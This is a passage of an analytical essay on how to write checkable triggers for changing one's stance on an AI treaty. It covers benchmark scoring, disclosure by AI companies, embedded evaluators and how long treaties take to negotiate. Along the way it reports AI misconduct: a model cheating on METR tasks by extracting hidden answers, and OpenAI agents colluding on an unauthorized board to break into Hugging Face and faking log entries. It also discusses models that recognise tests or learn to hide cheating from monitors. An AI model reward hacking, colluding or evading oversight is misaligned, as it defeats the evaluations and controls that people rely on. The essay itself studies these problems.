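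To pass the test, a trigger needs a quantity, a threshold, a measuring procedure, a date and a rule for disputed cases. For a single event such as an escape, the quantity is the number of cases and the threshold is one. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 percent, and that forecasters whose predicted event hasn't happened tend to say that it almost did or eventually will. A threshold rules out the first excuse, and a date rules out the second.

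Forecasting organizations try to write questions specific enough to settle. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting company, does this. "Market conditions" is too vague to forecast until someone says how to measure them and over what period. The average U.S. tariff rate on imports from China on January 31, 2022, is much easier to forecast. Even that needs a named source, because economists can average tariffs by product or by the value of trade. Platforms also plan for wording that fails. Metaculus, for example, can annul a question whose terms don't fit what happened.

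### One model, several scores

A trigger may seem specific enough if it relies on a number from a respected tester. Suppose a skeptic says she will support a treaty if METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon at 40 hours or more. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time.

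METR's (2026) time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating are discarded, and to more than 270 if they count as successes. The skeptic can therefore say that the model fell far short of 40 hours, while a supporter can say that it passed easily.

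Wide margins of error add to the problem. The 95 percent interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the one around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

The skeptic should pick the scoring rule that fits her concern. Cheating should count as failure if she worries about how much legitimate work AI could take over. If she worries about AI that gets around restrictions, cheating is itself evidence, and she would do better to make it a separate trigger than to let it raise a skill score.

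The other example is a trigger that requires a model to score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize built to test how well AI learns an unfamiliar task without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

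Besides the harness, the trigger needs to specify the reasoning-effort setting and the set of games. Within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on reasoning effort, and ARC Prize keeps some games public and others semi-private. "Human level" would be no clearer a threshold than 90 percent. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, but scores also depend on how many moves a player needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

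Differences between harnesses have already misled journalists. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the difference. OpenAI had found in July that retaining reasoning and compressing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, so part of the apparent leap came from the settings.

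Either harness is a valid choice. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its own products, which suit someone who wants to know what those products can do. The table gives repaired versions of both triggers, assuming the skeptic counts cheating as failure and chooses the Standard harness.

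| Part | Time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | METR finds that a model has a time horizon of at least 40 hours | A model scores at least 90 percent |
| Quantity | 50 percent time horizon on software tasks | Score on the semi-private games |
| Threshold | An estimate of at least 40 hours, with the lower end of the 95 percent interval at 20 hours or more | At least 90 percent |
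| Measuring procedure | METR's published figure, with cheating counted as failure | ARC Prize's published score in the Standard harness, at any reasoning effort |
| Date | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2028 |
| Disputed cases | Figures that METR does not consider robust do not count. If METR has published no robust figure for a leading model by the date, a named panel decides | If ARC Prize changes the games or the harness, a named panel decides whether the new scores are comparable |

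GPT-5.6 Sol does not meet the repaired time-horizon trigger, and Astra does not meet the repaired ARC-AGI-3 trigger. Anyone can check the harness, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between the two. The time-horizon column includes a panel because models may become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Without the panel, the trigger could become impossible to meet just as AI became most capable.

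### Triggers that occur without the danger

A trigger can also be so narrow that it occurs without the outcome its author feared. Test scores are especially prone to this because they are easy to specify, and a model can reach a score without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of AI coding. It gives models real problems from open-source software and runs automatic checks on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* give the reasons. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected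 correct solutions.

That comes to about 82 problems, or a sixth of the test. A model could fail all of them despite writing good code, while one that had memorized the expected answers would pass. If a skeptic had promised in 2025 to support a treaty once a model scored 95 percent, that score might have reflected the model's training data more than its skill. She would also have needed a rule for what to do if experts stopped trusting the test before her deadline.

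Supporters' conditions can fail in the same way. Suppose a supporter agrees to stop backing a halt once METR detects cheating in fewer than 1 percent of its test runs. Developers could reach that figure by making models honest, or by training them until they cheat in ways METR does not notice. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, for this reason. It likewise took the faults that came to light in GPT-5.6 Sol as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. The supporter's trigger would therefore have to include a test of METR's detection, such as whether it can find cheating that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

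Even a sound test that nobody has trained for may have little to do with the concern. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides think that by 2027 or 2028 AI could outscore the best human experts on most existing tests, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. Yet neither would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. If both sides expect a high score, defining it more precisely does not make it better evidence.

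Researchers disagree about how well test scores indicate real-world usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could be superhuman on SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers. The AI 2027 forecasters consider some tests, such as RE-Bench, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both could reasonably use a benchmark in a condition, but they would first have to say what they think the score implies about the world. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on its own test as proof of general intelligence, since the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

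### Several indicators and a counting rule

The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance (Tetlock 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*). His example is whether China will become more aggressive, a question that matters to policymakers but that nobody can settle as worded. It is easy to settle whether China and the Philippines have had a naval clash, but the answer is only weak evidence about China's intentions. He suggests combining many such indicators, including fishing disputes, drone sales and defense spending, each of which provides a little evidence on the larger question. Ideally, commentators on opposite sides would choose the indicators themselves and say how much each result would change their views.

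Margaret Levi objected from the audience that China might have a particular reason for each of these actions, so together they might not mean that the country is more aggressive. Tetlock agreed, but replied that they still shift the probability toward that conclusion. That is not enough for a mind-change condition, which must also specify how many indicators have to occur before its author changes her stance.

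Take Sam, the skeptic from the previous section, who puts the risk at 1 percent and has a decision threshold of 10 percent. Suppose he fears AI that can do advanced research and cannot be controlled. He agrees to support a treaty if any two of these three things happen by December 31, 2028:

- METR publishes a time horizon that meets the repaired trigger in the table.
- AI systems working without help complete at least eight of ten unpublished research projects, and the scientists who set the projects accept the results.
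- The UK's AI Security Institute reports that a model in ordinary use disabled or evaded its developer's monitoring.

Suppose each indicator has a 50 percent chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 10 percent chance if it isn't, and that the indicators are independent in each case. If p is the chance of a single indicator occurring, the chance of at least two out of three is 3p² − 2p³. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one.

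| Counting rule | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Sam's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87.5% | 27.1% | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| At least two | 50% | 2.8% | 18 | 15% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% | 125 | 56% |

One indicator is not enough to take Sam past his threshold. All three would be convincing, but if he required all three, he would miss seven catastrophes in eight. If he requires two, he has an even chance of a warning and few false alarms.

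Levi's worry applies again if the indicators share a cause. Suppose that, whether or not catastrophe is coming, there is a 5 percent chance that a new training method makes models look good on both the METR tasks and the research projects without making them more dangerous. The likelihood ratio for two indicators then drops from 18 to about 7, and Sam's estimate rises only to about 6.5 percent. He should therefore choose indicators that are unlikely to fail together, even if each is a little weaker.

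He should also check that any two of the three results would worry him. An AI system that does as it is told could still have a long time horizon and complete research projects successfully. If he thinks loss of control is essential, he can require the monitoring failure and either of the other two results. He also needs to say what happens if a test becomes unusable. If he still requires two results when only two tests remain, his chance of a warning falls from 50 to 25 percent.

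### Putting the question to a panel

Many experts distrust any list of indicators because good judgment also draws on things that nobody thought to write down. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR rejected all three of its time-horizon figures but still concluded, from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A condition that allowed only the time horizon would have excluded that reasoning.

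A trigger that depends on judgment can pass the clairvoyance test if it specifies whose judgment counts. Tetlock credits Drazen Prelec of MIT with the idea of asking forecasters to predict whether a panel of experts would conclude, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than it was in 2015. A clairvoyant could answer without defining "aggressive" or judging Russia herself, because she would know what the panel would conclude.

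Someone could write a trigger about AI in the same way. For example, seven named researchers would vote by secret ballot on December 1, 2028, on whether AI companies can reliably shut down their most capable models. The trigger would occur if at least five voted no. An abstention would count as a yes, and a named deputy would replace anyone who could not serve. A trigger like "broad scientific consensus" is less specific because it leaves open which scientists count and how many must agree.

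A vote gives a clear result even when the panelists interpret the question differently. Some may take "reliably" to mean 99 times out of 100 and others every time, and the author may have meant something else. She can ask them to publish their reasons, but if she keeps the right to overrule them, the trigger is no longer settled. She also has to consider who sits on the panel and how much a vote of five to two would change her own estimate. If the vote would hardly change her estimate, she can still use it as one indicator among several.

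## Whether outsiders can see that the condition is met

The seven researchers in that example would vote on whether AI companies can reliably shut down their most capable models, but the companies hold most of the evidence. If they share none of it, the vote will still give a clear result, but that result will mostly reflect what the researchers already believed.

Someone writing a condition should ask whether the evidence exists, whether anyone outside the company or government that holds it can see it, and whether the person who judges it stands to gain from a particular answer. A company may keep complete records of what its models did but show them to nobody, or only to auditors who depend on it for their income. If nobody recorded what a model did, even an independent auditor may be unable to find out.

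Some resolution sources require much more trust than others. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Resolution source | How it works | What outsiders take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | A company reports a result about itself | The records, the method and the judgment |
| Commissioned check | Advisers whom the company engaged confirm its report | The records, and the advisers' willingness to contradict a client |
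| Limited review | Outsiders examine what the company agrees to show them, and it can remove text from their report | That nothing decisive was out of scope or in the removed text |
| Embedded review | Outsiders work inside the company with much the same access as staff, and publish without its permission | The outsiders' skill and independence |
| Reproduced result | Unconnected groups repeat the measurement | That the groups did not all make the same mistake |

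An error is easier to discover when other people can see the evidence, though a company's statement may be true and an independent finding wrong. A government institute could belong in several of these rows, depending on what companies show it and who controls publication. It may also have a stake, for instance if its government wants the country's own AI companies to win.

Reproduced results seem to be rare in safety research. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. None cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside team's attack on its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but even the top of the 95 percent interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28 percent.

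### Anthropic's figure for AI-led research

Both camps have reasons to care how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Narayanan has proposed a trigger based on AI companies' internal use of agents, and IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants to set thresholds for automated AI research. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into applying AI or making further automation safer.

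Public tests cannot show when a company reaches such a threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that direct evidence of AI speeding up AI development has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, the Georgetown center where Lohn works, describes the evidence now available as almost entirely "patchy, voluntary releases".

Anthropic released one such figure in September 2026, reporting that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads",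 AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Anthropic's own post, its models made the ratings.

An outsider can read the definitions and confirm that Anthropic published the number, but cannot rate a sample of the records to see whether the result is also 26 percent. This matters because much of the work is close to the boundary. More than 90 percent of it was at AL3 or above and none reached AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3, one level below "leads". If the models had rated a tenth of that work one level higher, the figure would have been about 32 percent.

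Suppose a skeptic promises to support a treaty if Anthropic reports by the end of 2027 that Claude drives at least 50 percent of its research and development. The condition is specific, but Anthropic controls whether it is met and could also stop publishing the figure. Anthropic might prefer a low figure to keep regulators away, or a high one to impress investors. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a broader AI slowdown a few days earlier, and a high figure also supports that call. These incentives would grow if a treaty depended on the number, and outsiders could not correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

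The figure is still evidence that a reader can reasonably update on. Generous rating might account for a few points, but it probably doesn't explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent if Anthropic rated both months the same way. To settle whether a condition is met, though, the figure would also have to convince people who dislike the answer.

A better trigger would have outsiders rate a random sample of work records at two or more companies. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics, which may be a step toward this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. An accountant could check the budget without deciding what "leads" means.

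### What METR could see of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

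The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Nobody outside Anthropic could run a check like this on the 26 percent.

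They still had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts. Their review was limited to seven questions and the period up to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the whole sequence, including the days after July 13. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says it validated its understanding with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, so for those later events the public has at best a check that OpenAI commissioned.

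OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Another weakness was that three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that these analysis agents tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot.

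METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that a review is not independent if the company can edit it and refuse to allow another. They also pointed out that METR could not run the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity.

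Whether this limited review is good enough depends on the trigger. It would settle whether AI agents had worked together to attack another company without their developer's permission. Hugging Face, a separate company from OpenAI, also had evidence of the break-in. The review would not settle whether OpenAI's new safeguards work or how often its models behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

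### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC adds that nobody has settled who should pay the evaluators, how much access they should have or whom they should report to.

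Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

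OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and described agreements covering four organizations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's two arrangements.

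| | METR on Hugging Face | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Messages and transcripts from an agreed period | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
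| What the outsiders can say about removals | Whether important information is missing | Whether they think the removals were justified | How removals affect their conclusions |

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to an embedded review. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, though it can share details when the stakes justify it.

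The other three organizations at OpenAI have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work more like a commissioned check.

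Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. Without Slack, assessors would struggle to check a research figure from OpenAI like Anthropic's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

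Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees also have to feel free to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people before the program began, and that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

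Someone writing a condition could now name METR's published findings on Anthropic as a resolution source. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so the writer should also state what happens if that access ends. A condition about the whole industry would need comparable access at the other companies.

### Tests that models recognize and projects that stay secret

Better access does not help if the test fails to show how a model normally behaves. Some models recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Apollo found in earlier work with OpenAI that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. Even a company with a complete record of a test can therefore not know how the model would behave outside the test.

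Nora, the concerned forecaster, puts the risk at 25 percent and would stop supporting a treaty below 10. Suppose a safe model passes a test 98 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent of the time and, for simplicity, that catastrophe is coming only if the model is dangerous. A pass would lower her estimate to about 6 percent. But if half of all dangerous models recognize the test and then pass as often as safe ones, a pass would lower it only to about 17 percent, and she would still support the treaty.

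A failed test is still strong evidence. With the same numbers, its likelihood ratio drops from 40 to about 20, which is enough to move Sam, the skeptic, from 1 percent to above his threshold of 10 percent. But he is only about half as likely to see a dangerous model fail. Both of them would do better to include evidence from ordinary use. Apollo plans to do this by investigating whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal work.

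Timing also limits what outside testers see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Companies may have used the model internally long before then, and Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams agree in *Asterisk* that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They want the public to learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents, and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end.

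Secrecy makes the absence of a report less reassuring. Sam's original crux, which would not reverse his stance by itself, has a 67 percent chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and just under 20 percent if it isn't. If he were certain to hear about it, hearing nothing would lower his estimate of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.41 percent. If outsiders would hear about it only half the time, the chances of a report fall to about 34 and 10 percent, and hearing nothing should lower his estimate only to 0.74 percent. Secret government projects are even harder to observe, because much of the evidence may come from rival intelligence services that have reasons not to publish it.

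### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some decisive evidence should not be public. A detailed report showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon might help a reader build one. Anthropic also says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors. A rule that only public evidence counts would exclude some of the most important triggers.

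The standard requires only that people without a stake can observe the trigger, and they can be a small group. A trusted body could examine the evidence in private and publish a yes or a no. For safety research, Navaie proposes a more gradual approach with four levels of disclosure. Whoever writes a mind-change condition would set the question in advance and name a body whose members both camps had helped to choose. The body would also need the option to answer "we could not tell" or "we were refused access", so that a company could not get a "no" by withholding its records. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already allows Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work.

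The body's mistakes limit how much its answer can change anyone's mind. If it has a 10 percent chance of saying yes when the trigger has not occurred, its "yes" can never have a likelihood ratio above 10, however alarming the secret evidence is. Sam needs a ratio above 11. He could ask the body to show its accuracy first on practice cases whose answers other people already know.

When the evidence comes from spying, even a one-word answer can reveal too much. If the question is whether a rival state has trained a model above a certain size, the rival can infer from a public "yes" that someone can see inside its program. A government might allow the answer to be published only once its source is safe, and by then it could be too late to act on it.

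## Whether the condition settles before it is too late

Even if the whole world learned of a trigger on the day it occurred, governments would need time to respond. A condition is in time only if

date the trigger settles + lead time < date of the irreversible outcome

Lead time runs from the trigger to the moment a policy response takes effect. For a treaty, it is the time governments take to recognize that they need one, negotiate it, bring it into force and start enforcing it. An irreversible outcome is one that later decisions cannot undo. Supporters usually mean people losing control of AI, while skeptics tend to mean a pause that never ends or an authority that nobody can dissolve.

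### How long treaties take

The table breaks down the lead time of three treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would outlaw nuclear explosions. The dates come mainly from two United Nations sources, UNODA's *History of the Treaty* and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, and from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

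| Part of lead time | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | First UN proposal in October 1958, first U.S. draft in August 1965 | First scientific warning in 1974, ozone hole reported in 1985 | Committee formed in 1982, substantive talks from January 1994 |
| Negotiation | To July 1968 (2 years 11 months) | May 1985 to September 1987 (2 years 4 months) | To September 1996 (2 years 8 months) |
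| Entry into force | March 1970 (1 year 8 months) | January 1989 (1 year 3 months) | Not yet, after 30 years |
| Enforcement | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program until 1991, and a stronger inspection agreement followed in 1997 | All members had phased out CFCs, the main chemicals, by 2010 | States have been building a monitoring system since November 1996 |

Formal negotiations took two to three years each time, while the other stages varied much more in length. The test ban has not entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. The average covers only treaties that states finished negotiating, and would be worse if it included negotiations that collapsed.

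A slow treaty can still succeed if the damage is slow and nature can repair it. UNEP expects the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 levels by the middle of this century, even though the phase-out of CFCs took two decades. The NPT had less time. Israel secretly became able to build a nuclear device in about 1967, while the negotiators were still at work.

### A sound trigger that settles too late

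The skeptic from the first section would endorse a treaty if a copied model ran for seven days outside its developer's control. Suppose this happens, and the UK's AI Security Institute confirms it on December 31, 2028, the last day her condition allows. Governments take six months to agree that they need a treaty. As with the Montreal Protocol, negotiation takes 28 months and entry into force another 15. Inspectors then need 12 months to start work, so the limits take effect 61 months after the confirmation, on January 31, 2034. If people lose control of AI at the end of 2032, the treaty is 13 months late, even though the skeptic kept her word. For the limits to take effect in time, her condition would have had to settle by November 30, 2027.

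Nobody knows the date of the irreversible outcome, so a more realistic calculation uses probabilities. Suppose that a catastrophe, if one is coming, has a 40 percent chance of arriving before the treaty takes effect. The treaty can then reduce only the remaining 60 percent of the risk, so r, the share of the risk it removes, falls from 0.30 to 0.18. With the invented costs used earlier, that raises the skeptic's decision threshold from 10 to almost 17 percent. If the runaway model raises her estimate to 12 percent, she can honestly reply that the treaty would come too late to justify its costs. A late trigger can therefore occur exactly as written and still leave her stance unchanged. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has raised a similar worry that Narayanan's proposed trigger could come too late.

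### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 explain when it makes sense to wait for better information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, is about whether to develop a natural area. An owner who waits may learn that the land is worth more untouched, and if it isn't, she can still build. Once she has built, the information is no use to her. She should therefore count the lost option as a cost of building, even if she doesn't mind risk. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry, shows that people who plan for the average future, as if it were certain, make irreversible choices too often.

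This argument favors waiting when action is irreversible and delay is not, but with AI both may be irreversible. The opponent from the earlier section, for example, puts the risk at 5 percent. A study due in two years has a 20 percent chance of raising her estimate to 17 percent, and will otherwise lower it to 2 percent. At 17 percent, the treaty would bring her a benefit of 5.1 and a loss of 3, for a net gain of 2.1, so the option of adopting it then is worth 0.2 × 2.1, or 0.42. But if the two-year delay halves r, the benefit falls to about 2.6, which is less than the loss. She would then oppose the treaty whatever the study found, and would gain nothing by waiting for it.

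Nora, the concerned forecaster at 25 percent, faces the opposite problem. She expects a net gain of 4.5 from the treaty. There is a 20 percent chance that her crux will lower her estimate to 6.2 percent, and she would then expect a net loss of about 1.1 from it. If nobody could repeal the treaty, waiting for the answer would be worth about 0.23 to her, but that gain disappears if the delay reduces r from 0.30 to 0.29. A clause that let states leave the treaty promptly and without loss would give her the same 0.23 with no delay.

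### Pauses and rules that may not end

Such a clause would be worth more to someone who thinks the treaty is likely to do harm. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for over ten years with no fixed end. Governments could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or write rules so strict that they amount to a ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett acknowledges that other moratoriums ended quickly, such as the one scientists observed on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

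Barnett expects AI to follow the German pattern for two reasons. First, a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a government that demands proof of safety could wait decades for it. Second, computers would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could release a sudden jump in capability, and governments would become more reluctant to lift it each year. As training became cheaper, enforcement would also have to become more intrusive. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, whose effects on institutions could outlast the pause.

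One commenter replied that states would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so a long pause is more likely to fail than to become permanent. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of people already live in closed autocracies. Such governments are therefore common, but it doesn't follow that states would submit to a global one. Another commenter thought it "foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button", and doubted that anyone could build one later.

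That second reply, about lead time, applies to Barnett's concession that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. As a mind-change condition, clear imminence would probably settle too late, because by his own account the enforcement would take extraordinary coordination to set up.

Supporters can try to prevent a permanent pause by saying what would end it. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, says development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible" and there is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to do it. If Barnett is right about proof, that condition might not be met for centuries. An exit condition based on test results, with a date for reviewing them, would reassure skeptics more.

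Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the U.S. government's AI Action Plan, worries more about poor rules that last than about a pause. His example, in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is open-source AI. If anyone can build and run powerful models, a few companies are less likely to dominate society, and early regulation might destroy that safeguard. But open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible. Ball says nobody knows enough yet, and ambitious rules could lock society into the outcome they were meant to prevent. He also expects groups whose jobs are at risk, such as teachers, to use any new AI regulator for their own purposes.

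Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that governments that wait until the risk is clear may act too late, and that early rules would give them time to learn from mistakes. He doubted that the situation would ever be stable enough for there to be a perfect time to regulate. Ball accepts early action where the problem is well defined. For example, he thinks it is close to a mathematical certainty that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so he supports replacing that encryption now.

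Ball opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but supported its successor, SB 53, the next year. He changed his position partly because OpenAI's o1-preview model convinced him that progress would be fast. He notes that in the meantime there was no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But waiting for evidence is riskier with a treaty, because a state legislature can respond within a year or so and countries negotiating a treaty almost certainly cannot.

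Few institutions are irreversible in the sense that extinction is. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* records that the NPT required its members to decide after 25 years how long it should last, and that they extended it indefinitely in 1995. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that this would let the nuclear powers keep theirs forever. But the indefinite extension did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and going on to develop nuclear weapons. A skeptic who calls an AI treaty irreversible therefore needs to explain what would stop states from leaving it. Easy exit would also be open to a dangerous state, and supporters of the treaty who want easy exit have to accept that risk.

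### The test that nobody should run

Ball's patience is justified only if the evidence eventually arrives, and for the claim that AI would cause human extinction, it may not. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that nobody should run the most direct test unless they are already confident that the claim is false. Less direct tests usually require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real.

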